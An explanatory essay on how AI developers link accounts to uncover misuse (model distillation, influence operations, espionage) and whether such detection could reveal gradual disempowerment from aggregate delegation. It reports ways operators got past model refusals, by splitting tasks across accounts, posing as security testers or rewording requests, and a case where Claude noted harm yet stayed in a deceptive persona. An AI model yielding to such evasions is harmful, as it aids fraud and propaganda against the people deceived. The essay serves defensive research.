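# Cross-account detection of AI misuse, and what it implies for detecting aggregate delegation

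## What a single conversation cannot show

Cross-account detection means comparing activity across many accounts on an AI service to find misuse that someone reading any one conversation could miss. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI use it against influence operations, fraud networks and rival firms that copy their models. Social media companies had already used similar methods against networks of fake profiles.

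Cross-account detection may also bear on a different problem. Some researchers worry that people could lose control of their institutions without any attack, because very many of them hand decisions to AI, each for a sensible reason. A single conversation would not show this either, and a tool that finds hidden networks might not detect it.

### Many accounts, one controller

An account is a registered identity for using an AI service. A session is one continuous conversation within an account, or one continuous run of an agent. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. One person may hold fifty accounts, and an entire firm may share one.

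A request for a model to act as an expert data analyst, ground its conclusions in real data and show its full reasoning is reasonable, and an analyst at almost any company could have typed it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a prompt of this kind as an approximation of ones the company saw in campaigns to copy its Claude models. Variations arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow capability. The campaigns used distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation needs answers in bulk and a single answer is almost no use to the copier, so the harm and much of the evidence are in the requests taken together.

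A common controller is the person or organisation that directs several accounts, which may look unrelated. Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* policy applies the same idea to social media, describing a network of assets under the control of "the same individual or individuals". In coordinated inauthentic behaviour, accounts work together while deceiving others about who is behind them. According to Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), the company takes down information operations because of how they behave, regardless of who runs them or what they post. The definition has to include deception because plenty of coordination is honest. For example, a company whose 300 employees all use one prompt template has coordinated accounts and a common controller, but it isn't deceiving anyone.

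A developer's threat-intelligence team investigates who is misusing its models, how, and through which accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the process. The team learns of concerning activity from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources. Investigators work out what the actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the actor is. They then ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the company's safeguards, and sometimes share it with governments and other firms.

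Published cases from this kind of work include the two clusters of ChatGPT accounts in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and the network of fake dating apps in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, so a developer may see only part of an operation. But there is still an operation to detect, run by someone who is doing something the developer forbids.

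### Many people, no controller

Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise handle. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to draft a letter, or a manager might let it choose which of forty applicants to interview. Aggregate delegation is many separate delegations that together have an effect on human control that no single one has.

Deferring to an AI is not harmful by definition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants in practice, distinguishes deference from what it terms situational disempowerment, which concerns whether a person sees reality accurately, knows what matters to them and acts on it. A person can defer to an AI and still do all three. The paper also outlines how single conversations could affect society at large. Teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone. If the values in what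 those teams produce differ systematically from the values people would have expressed alone, economically and culturally important work will drift away from human values as the teams succeed.

That route begins with something wrong in individual conversations, at least on average, but aggregate delegation can occur without it. Everyone involved could be clear-headed, well informed and pleased with the result, so it takes a further argument to explain why the combined delegation should worry anyone.

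### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), gives the best-known version of this argument. It starts from the question of why economies, cultures and states serve people to the extent that they do. One reason is that people control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems have needed people in order to function, and this dependence works as a safeguard, although nobody designed it as one. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to keep them healthy, schooled and more or less willing. A firm that depends on its staff has to take into account that they may object or leave.

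AI replaces human labour and judgement a piece at a time for ordinary reasons, usually because the machine is cheaper or better. As institutions need people less, they are under less pressure to stay responsive to them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the explicit controls weaken as well. Where a system already serves people badly, AI may make things worse by pursuing the system's existing aims more effectively. Society also cannot rely on one part to correct another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people buy and vote. On this account, people could lose influence in a way that is effectively irreversible, without any machine seizing power or any person intending it.

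*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, describes how people and institutions could transfer consequential decisions to systems that appear more capable, efficient or reliable, until they keep formal authority but have lost effective influence. The paper sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost their practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and they must have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. A society that has handed over a great deal but could take it back next year does not meet the second condition. The paper represents effective influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but notes that this number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest.

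This reasoning about incentives explains how lawful, separate, sensible choices might add up to something bad, but it does not establish that they are doing so.

### Would it matter if the AI were aligned?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, raises probably the most serious objection. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI, which pursues aims its users would reject, or end with a few people holding power. Without misalignment, a general loss of control is hard to explain. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Humans with money would still decide which cultural products sell. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would have truthful assistants to warn them, and these leaders are few enough to strike a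 deal. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite technically aligned AI are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

He also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI might serve their interests better than they do. If so, a rising count of delegated decisions could be good news.

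Defenders of the argument reply that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. An AI that does what its developer and buyer want, and settles conflicts between them tolerably, is aligned in the usual sense. But the buyer is often an institution, whose interests can differ from those of the people nominally in charge of it, let alone the public's. For example, the British tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but unlike medieval kings, he does not have a large say in customs duties and cannot spend the proceeds. Wealth and taxation do not avoid this problem, because both depend on a state to enforce them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about legal protection. Laws that remained binding after people had lost their leverage would protect them, but that protection would then depend entirely on the alignment of whoever enforced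 the laws.

The royal example shows that formal power can outlast real power. But it is poor evidence that real power drains away unnoticed, because English kings lost many of their powers publicly, through civil war, an execution and a deposition.

On balance, the reply is a good answer to the idea that alignment, in the usual sense, settles the matter. It is weaker support for the claim that all of humanity loses out. The remaining gap is smaller than it looks, because Davidson finds the dynamics much more convincing as a story in which most people lose influence while those who own capital and control AI keep theirs, and that would still be bad for most people.

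He also argues that gradual problems give people time to understand them as they unfold and to respond, with AI to help. Jedlička (2026), writing from a sociological perspective in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They depict a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and push back.

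People may well oppose aggregate delegation, but they have to know about it first. A worker who loses a job knows it, and so does the union. But when nobody has added up the individual decisions to delegate, their combined effect has no obvious victim and no date on which it happened. The optimistic view that people will respond in time therefore depends on somebody detecting the problem while a response is still possible.

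### Four hundred councils

In a hypothetical country, 500 local councils each decide who may build what in their area. Over a few years, 400 of them start letting an AI assistant decide planning applications. The assistant checks each application against the local plan and writes the decision with its reasons, and an official signs it. The law allows councils to use software and requires an official's signature, so no council breaks a rule. None of them knows what the others are doing.

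In one session, an official might upload drawings for a kitchen extension, get the assistant's recommendation to approve it on condition that the side window has frosted glass, and sign the approval. A threat-intelligence analyst who read the whole exchange would correctly find nothing wrong with it.

If one council out of 500 uses the assistant and the arrangement goes badly, it can borrow planning officers from its neighbours, and anyone who doubts its decisions can compare them with those of the 499 councils where people still decide. If 400 councils use it, there are fewer posts for planning officers, so fewer people train for the job, and most of the decisions available for comparison also come from an assistant. The four-hundredth council uses the assistant exactly as the first did, so the loss of a fallback comes from the total number of councils using it.

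How the 400 go about it matters a good deal. In a harmless version, officials read the drafts and send some back. A resident who objects reaches someone with the knowledge and authority to change the outcome, and the councils could return to their old way of working within a few months. Permits may even be quicker and fairer than before, as Davidson would expect. In a harmful version, the signature is a formality. The officers who could assess a drawing have retired, and decisions change little when voters elect councillors who want more flats or fewer. Both versions could produce the same prompts, documents and signatures.

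The developer might have trouble even counting the councils. If all 400 bought the assistant through one software supplier, the developer might see only a single busy account. This is roughly the reverse of the problem posed by a hidden controller who splits one operation across hundreds of accounts.

The comparison with misuse may not carry over, partly because the councils are not deceiving anyone. Still, the methods that expose a common controller work by finding similarity across accounts, and 400 councils doing the same job with the same assistant ought to look similar. It is unclear whether those methods would identify the councils and, if so, whether anything they measure could distinguish an official who reads the draft from one who only signs it.

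## How investigators tie accounts to one controller

Many published investigations start with one suspicious account and then search for related ones. Investigators look for linking signals, which are shared features, such as a payment card or an oddly specific prompt, that suggest the accounts have a common controller.

Starting from a known account makes the search much easier. Suppose a service has a million accounts, and any two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some feature. If investigators compare one suspect account with all the others, they should get about one accidental match. If they compare every pair of accounts, about 500 billion in all, they should get about 500,000. A feature that works well for extending a known case can therefore be useless for finding a new one. Anthropic has tools that look for coordinated activity across many accounts, but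 a search that wide needs very rare features, or several features at once.

### From a first lead to new detectors

Investigators sometimes get their lead from outside the company. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a pro-Russian media operation in the Central African Republic that it found through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. A warning from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own platform led Anthropic's investigators to a Kenyan operation that wrote fake grassroots posts.

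A blocked request can also be a lead. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters that sort requests by risk, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Staff looked further because the work was meant for a military institute. They found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

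Next, investigators review what the account has been doing. An AI developer can see things that a social media company usually can't, because operators use the model to plan a campaign and pick its targets before they post anything. Operators also reveal details about themselves and their work. The operators of three Iranian accounts disguised where they were connecting from but named their locations, institutions and jobs in conversation. Some of the people in OpenAI's June 2026 case asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which described the operation's aims and how they hoped to avoid detection.

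The review gives investigators something to search for, such as a web domain, the name of a script or a repeated instruction. For example, Anthropic started from one account and used the technical traces it recovered to map the rest of the operation behind a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. A search can also begin with traces that other people have collected. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers North Koreans who used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. Public reporting led Anthropic to many of their accounts, and intelligence exchanged privately with partners led it to more.

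An account that turns up in such a search has not necessarily been misused. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of freelancers in Russia who were building software for a swarm of attack drones, and eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. Investigators can use links to decide which accounts to examine, but they still have to read what is in them.

Investigators also check what they find in an account against public material, since a developer can't see what happens to output after it leaves the service. One account was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, apparently for a surveillance company. Anthropic compared the system with a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023, and the capabilities matched closely.

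Investigators may know that one person runs a set of accounts without knowing who pays that person. For example, Anthropic concluded that an operation against Uyghurs in Syria served the Chinese government's interests, but had only low confidence that a contractor, rather than a state security body, was running it. The person or organisation that an investigation names as the common controller may therefore be acting for someone it has not identified.

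Investigators sometimes ban accounts before they know who controls them. In the espionage case described below, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that staff spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. Early bans limit the damage, but a determined operator can open new accounts. The people behind the chikungunya platform were back within days. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind large networks of throwaway accounts, so that it can act against the whole operation.

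The last step is to build new detectors from what the case revealed. These can work before an account sends its first prompt. In October 2024, a North Korean group known for hiding malware in fake job tests opened four Claude accounts, using internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to North Korea. According to Anthropic, automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the others without using them. Such a check takes little effort to run and is accurate as long as the group keeps using addresses that someone has already published.

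### Registration, payment and network data

Every account has some record of how it was opened, who pays for it and where its traffic comes from. Payment details can be a strong signal because few people let a stranger use their card. When Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude in February 2026, its evidence against DeepSeek included payment methods that several accounts shared. Anthropic also used request metadata, such as when and from where someone sent a request, to trace activity to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In a separate campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI.

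Anthropic attributes the largest copying campaign it has reported to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then saved the reasoning and answers to train Alibaba's Qwen models.

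The requests came through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. One contained nearly 5,000 accounts that hid their origin and who was paying. When Anthropic banned that pool, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the other. A move like this can help investigators link the pools, because the same unusual requests stop in one and start in the other.

But some of the accounts were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese company. This happens because AI companies in China often reach Claude through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. Accounts from one proxy service may share cards, addresses and network routes even when their customers are unrelated. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. To identify the customer, investigators need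 other evidence, such as the content of the requests.

The same problem can arise inside one account. One account that Anthropic investigated was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and it had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had used it to write a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anyone who took the account for a single person would have attributed all the customers' activity to the person who wrote that application.

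Billing records can also point to an innocent party. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month used AI only through stolen API keys, the credentials that let software call an AI model. To the developer, the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

Even so, this kind of data can be valuable when the conversations reveal little, as with a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, and users paid to keep talking. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas, which had talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine.

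The studio's standing instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any exchange, although in a few sampled cases Claude did note the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. Anthropic does not explain what first led it to the studio. It reports that most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks, and that it often disrupts such accounts through general checks for account abuse. Those checks can catch groups of throwaway accounts without anyone recognizing that the romance is fake.

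### Identical prompts and output formats

People who run large operations usually automate them, which makes their requests repetitive. One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that has been out of power since the 2024 uprising. A custom program requested the same batch each time: 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The output was for livestreams aimed at rural viewers with limited literacy. The operator wrote in internal messages that "no one knows the news is fake", which shows the deception was deliberate.

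Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which is what 100 batches would produce. Split evenly across 29 accounts, that would be only three or four batches each, which isn't much activity for one account. But requests for the same peculiar batch from 29 accounts are hard to explain without a common controller.

The format is good evidence because its details are arbitrary. Anyone who writes fake news needs headlines, but the job doesn't require 15 of them alongside exactly three stories. If two accounts both ask for "a short news article with a headline", that is little evidence that they share a controller. A shared odd number, misspelling or unusual file name is better evidence than a long shared prompt made up of standard phrases.

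A shared format can link pieces of work without showing that all of them are harmful. The Kenyan operator asked for batches of exactly 50 posts, some praising a government minister and others claiming that the opposition was falling apart. Requests for retail brand marketing used the same template, which is good evidence that one person did both jobs. But a detector built on the template alone would flag the retail adverts as well as the political propaganda.

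Similar traffic is least reliable as evidence of a single controller when many people have copied the same tool. Several of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used publicly available attack software or versions of it. Anyone who downloads such software gets much the same instructions and division of work between agents, so two unconnected hackers can produce very similar traffic.

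### Shared agent memory files

An AI agent generally starts each session without memory of the last one, so its users keep standing instructions and notes in files that it reads at the start. Investigators can use these memory files to link accounts when registration data does not.

Anthropic's best example is an influence operation aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. Its accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but the people behind them all used one AI agent platform, which they called Viktor. Each workspace had its own memory files listing banned words, approved sources and rules for managing social media accounts. One user loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into memory for others to reuse, and Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace.

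The operation seriously harmed people who did not know they were involved. Its operators had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. They also compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories.

A long memory file is stronger evidence than a single prompt because it contains many separate choices, and people revise it over time. Two strangers might ban the same word from their posts, but they are unlikely to write the same list and later change it in the same ways. But the file does not prove who is in charge. Anthropic identified at least four people in the operation who worked for media outlets of the MEK's political front, and saw references to a committee that approved content. The company considered central direction likely but could not verify how much control anyone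 had.

Files also spread from one operator to another. Anthropic found that one influence operator was preparing a course to teach the workflow to others. If 50 students enrolled, they might all load the teacher's files into their own agents, and investigators would see 50 similar accounts, each with a different controller.

Stored context can link sessions as well as accounts, as it did in the 2025 espionage operation that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The software collected results from many sessions and used them to select the next step, while structured notes recorded stolen credentials and each attack's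 progress.

The attackers' own system therefore had information about the whole operation, while Claude received it in pieces. The activity was eventually detected because it was sustained. The case is good evidence that a pattern over time can expose work that looks harmless task by task. But Anthropic does not explain how its investigators linked the sessions, so the case is little help in identifying which features they used.

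### Timing

Accounts that repeatedly act at the same moment may be following the same schedule or controlled by the same software. On 11 September 2025, a set of apparently independent news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic treated this as a sign of coordination. Its investigators found about 70 such sites, all registered from France within ten weeks and running on shared infrastructure behind a single installation of the publishing software. This let them trace the sites to one operator's account and to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency.

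The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. It also had about 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters. But Anthropic had only one Claude account to ban. The operator had created these identities elsewhere, so linking them depended mostly on evidence from the open web.

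The three-minute gap was persuasive because the articles were nearly the same and came from supposedly rival newsrooms. Otherwise, the timing could have had a common cause, an outside factor that makes unconnected people act alike. For example, newspapers publish at the same moment when an embargo lifts, and students ask for help with essays the night before a deadline.

Suspicious timing has the same weakness. When Anthropic released a new model during a copying campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A copier would be expected to switch quickly, but many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day. Anthropic attributed the campaign to MiniMax using metadata and technical infrastructure, then checked the campaign's timing against the company's public product plans.

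### Text matched to posts found online

Investigators can also search the web for text and images that an account generated. A distinctive paragraph that appears on X an hour later connects the AI account to the social media account that posted it, and the poster's other activity may expose the rest of a network.

OpenAI used this method on two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that it banned and described in June 2026. Users of one cluster posed as Americans and wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Users of the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Investigators found the generated text and images on X, posted by accounts that were probably fake.

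The investigators then tried to extend the second network to another group of X accounts, which had been falsely claiming that ChatGPT had exposed their personal data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT, so the investigators could not link them by matching posts to ChatGPT's output. But some had reposted a message from the banned cluster. Accounts from both groups had also quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. Every account that quoted it looked fake, with a creation date in late 2025 and few or no followers. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were probably part of one operation.

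That conclusion is plausible but weaker than the match between ChatGPT output and posts on X, because it depends on behaviour that outsiders can imitate. OpenAI was also investigating attacks on itself. X appears to have suspended the accounts independently, which gives the conclusion some support.

The evidence linking the network to an earlier Chinese influence operation was even weaker. One X account in the network had shared images of the Philippine president that also appeared in that operation. OpenAI judged this overlap insufficient to establish a connection, which seems right, since anyone can repost an image.

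OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how investigators matched text generated by a cluster of users in Russia to posts on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. The posts led investigators beyond the AI accounts to the International Burke Institute, which many of them promoted. The institute was a supposed expert community in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, and its website listed famous academics as its experts. Investigators found that 34 of the 36 institute articles they examined came from elsewhere on the internet, some of them credited to the wrong author.

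ChatGPT had not written the articles, so the accounts alone would have revealed only a few people promoting a think tank. The posts led investigators to the website, which showed what the promotion was for. A text match can show where something appeared without showing who arranged it, and investigators could not establish how the operators in Russia were related to the handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

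It also gives only a minimum, because investigators miss text that an operator rewrote, posted in a private group or never used. Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to material from Russian state media, including copy that went on air, but could not determine how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

### What the signals would return for 400 councils

The 400 councils that let an AI assistant decide planning applications share a product and a task but have no common controller. If each bought the assistant directly, registration and payment data would show 400 public bodies, each using its own name and paying its own bill. Investigators would find no hidden link between them and wouldn't need one, since the developer could count the councils from its customer list.

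If a group of customers all bought AI through one software supplier, investigators would identify the supplier as the common controller. The supplier maintains the software but isn't responsible for the decisions made with it.

The other signals would probably make the councils look more coordinated than many of the real operations. The supplier's template would give every decision the same headings and standard conditions. Every council's assistant might load the same memory file of national planning rules, much as the MEK-aligned accounts loaded a shared playbook. Legal deadlines would bunch the work at certain times of the month. If the councils published their decisions, investigators could match nearly all of them to the assistant's drafts.

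One of the surveillance cases shows how this kind of similarity can arise. Anthropic found two Iranian units that shared no code or staff but used Claude to solve the same technical problems, because both fed information into the same central database. State security bodies were behind both units, and the purpose was repression. The councils' prompts would also look alike because of a shared system, but that system would be an ordinary commercial product.

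An investigation of the councils would also be hard to start, because nobody has sent a tip and no filter has blocked a request. It could not end in the usual way either, since there would be no operator to expose and no account to ban.

In a misuse case, investigators compare a model's output with public posts to find out where it went. With a council, text matching could still be used to compare each draft with the published decision and see what the official changed. If a council issued 2,000 decisions in a year and every one was identical to its draft, someone ought to ask why. The comparison would not show whether anyone had read the drafts, because an official who checks one carefully and agrees with it will also sign it unchanged.

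## What the published cases can and cannot prove

Developers often present their investigations as a way to catch what no single conversation would reveal, but one prompt can be enough to start a case. OpenAI describes an approach that "focuses on patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Yet in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*, Myers reports that staff at an election centre OpenAI opened on 29 October 2026 examine ChatGPT prompts that software has flagged as attempts to create false text or images about the election.

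How often investigators really needed the wider pattern matters for delegation, because a council official's prompts contain nothing to flag.

### Nine influence operations

Anthropic's September 2026 report has nine case studies of influence operations. The table shows, for each one, the number of accounts, how the company found it, and whether the user revealed the deception in a session, by describing it or by asking for something that made it obvious. "Partly" means the requests were slanted or improper but could have come from an openly partisan newsroom. The last column gives Anthropic's rating on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category 6.

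| Case | Accounts | How Anthropic found it | Did a session reveal the deception? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | 1 | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Partly: user dictated pro-Russian talking points and loyalty contracts | 4 |
| Fake news sites run from France | 1 | Wider investigation of the region | Not reported | 2 |
| Malaysia | 1 | Internal detection | Yes: Claude built controls for about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
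| Russian state media | 4 | Internal detection | Partly: one user had Claude present unverified claims as confirmed | Not rated |
| Iranian state bodies | 3 | Internal investigation | Yes: users named their institutions and their "soft war" | 3 |
| Bangladesh | 29 | Internal investigation | Unclear: operator wrote of "fake news" in internal messages | 3 |
| MEK-aligned | Not stated | Internal investigation | Yes: user told Claude to pose as a real activist | 2 |
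| Kenya | 1 | Tip from OpenAI | Yes: user asked for posts that hid the coordination | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1, though Anthropic later writes "accounts" | Internal investigation | Yes: user wanted UN testimony that hid the UAE's role | 3 |

Five of the nine cases involve one account. Anthropic describes the Russian case as four operations and the Iranian case as three, with one account per operation. Counting operations instead of cases gives a total of 14, and Anthropic reports a single account for 12 of them. Only the Bangladeshi and MEK-aligned operations clearly required anyone to link accounts.

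In at least five cases, a session revealed the deception. The Kenyan operator told Claude to make posts look like spontaneous public comment instead of a coordinated campaign. The Malaysian operator presented its platform as a defence against disinformation but had Claude build dashboards for running the fake accounts. Claude refused some of the requests and identified one document as material for political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued.

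The Central African case is harder to judge. The user ran daily content for a radio station, and most of it looked like the work of a local journalist. The user also had Claude help score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was politically weighted, the user kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. An attentive reader would have seen a newsroom under tight political control, but only a wider investigation revealed the user's connection to Politology, an influence group that grew out of Wagner.

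A "yes" in the table does not mean that every session would have been enough on its own to reveal the misuse. Anthropic does not report how many sessions contained the revealing passages, and its staff wrote the summaries after they knew what each user was doing.

The published cases are even less clear about how Anthropic first noticed most of these users. Two cases began with outside tips. Anthropic credits the other seven to its own detections or investigations, which could mean that a filter flagged one prompt or that software found several similar accounts. So none of the nine cases shows that comparing accounts can uncover an operation nobody had suspected.

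### A campaign diary in one account

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who revealed much more. In mid-October 2025 the user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to become Japan's prime minister. The plan had six parts, including complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents and posts to stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Lyngaas (2026), in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT*, compares the account to a diary.

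Either request would have alarmed a reader on its own, and together they showed that the refusal had not stopped the campaign. The progress report named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI's investigators found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October. One X account that used the hashtag had earlier insulted Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, which connected the campaign to older harassment. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so a search for matching ChatGPT output would have missed them.

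The user's other reports described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province and more than 100 tactics. Investigators could check some of this. The user wrote that operators had spread a false story about the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, using a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone, and Voice of America had reported such a rumour in 2023. But OpenAI could not confirm everything, and some claims were about offline activity, such as operators posing as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident.

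Progress reports deserve some suspicion because the people who write them want to impress their superiors. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two cases, one of which is a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had played no part in them. A session can therefore show investigators what a user is trying to do but mislead them about how much the user has done.

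### Where the rest of the operation was

A conversation can look harmless because the rest of the operation is in other accounts, in other sessions of the same account, or outside the AI service. Comparing accounts is necessary only when the pattern is spread across several of them.

The clearest example of such a pattern is a malware project that OpenAI named ScopeCreep. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025), a Russian-speaking developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation to make one small improvement to the program, and then abandoned the account. One request was for help debugging code that contacted a website, a routine programming task. Another was for a way to exempt files from Windows Defender's virus scans, which is more suspicious, though system administrators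 sometimes have a legitimate reason to do it.

The finished program stole passwords and login cookies from people who thought they were downloading an aiming aid for video games. Someone had to combine the conversations to see how the program developed. The campaigns to copy Claude also divided their work among accounts.

The UAE operator, by contrast, seems to have kept five lines of work in one account. They included about 300 fake influencer accounts, a front charity that copied a real Swiss organisation's identity, and files on 18 members of the European Parliament. The operator also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. A speech about abuses in Sudan looks like ordinary advocacy unless one also reads the plans for the front charity. A standing file described the mission across hundreds of sessions, so nobody had to work out the connection. Even without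 such a file, a developer could find this kind of pattern by reading one customer's history.

In other cases, the deception happened after the text left the service. OpenAI describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, who generated seven short posts from a single prompt, as a social media manager might. Investigators found six of the posts on X, each under a different account with no declared connection to Rybar. Comparing ChatGPT accounts would not have exposed this, because the separate identities existed only on X.

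The users in the Russian state-media case wrote captions, scripts and articles, much as other editors do. Their outlets then repeated one another's claims until the claims seemed independently confirmed. The dating-app studio also kept its deception outside the conversation, in its adverts. In Anthropic's nine influence cases, missing outside context was a problem at least as often as missing links between accounts.

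### Which cases developers publish

Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. This selection could distort the table in either direction. Operators who name their employers are easier to identify, and an identified operator makes a better case study, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless operators. But a developer has little reason to write about someone whose first prompt was so blatant that a filter blocked it, and including those users would raise the share of misuse that is visible in one conversation. It is unclear which effect is larger.

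The detailed cases also cover very little of what developers do. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. By November 2026 it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week over attempts to copy its models, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. The two figures count different things, and both leave out the operations OpenAI missed, so neither gives a success rate. Anthropic's September report does not estimate missed operations either, or count the users the company banned by mistake.

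Outsiders can check part of the evidence. Anthropic lists web domains and social media accounts from many of its cases, so journalists can look for them. OpenAI describes a Russian-run campaign whose articles appeared on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI's investigators searched the university library's catalogue and did not find him, and anyone can repeat that search. Meta supplied the original lead and banned the Facebook pages that carried the campaign's posts.

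Outsiders cannot see the prompts, payment records or other signals that connect one AI account to another, so they have to trust the developer about the evidence that matters most for cross-account detection.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a much larger set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. They also devised a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

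One result supports looking beyond individual requests. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score, with a correlation of 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. The Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group's software chained steps together with little human help. An analyst who only counted suspicious techniques would have placed the group among ordinary hackers. The result depends on Anthropic's own scoring system, but it fits what the company reported about the attack.

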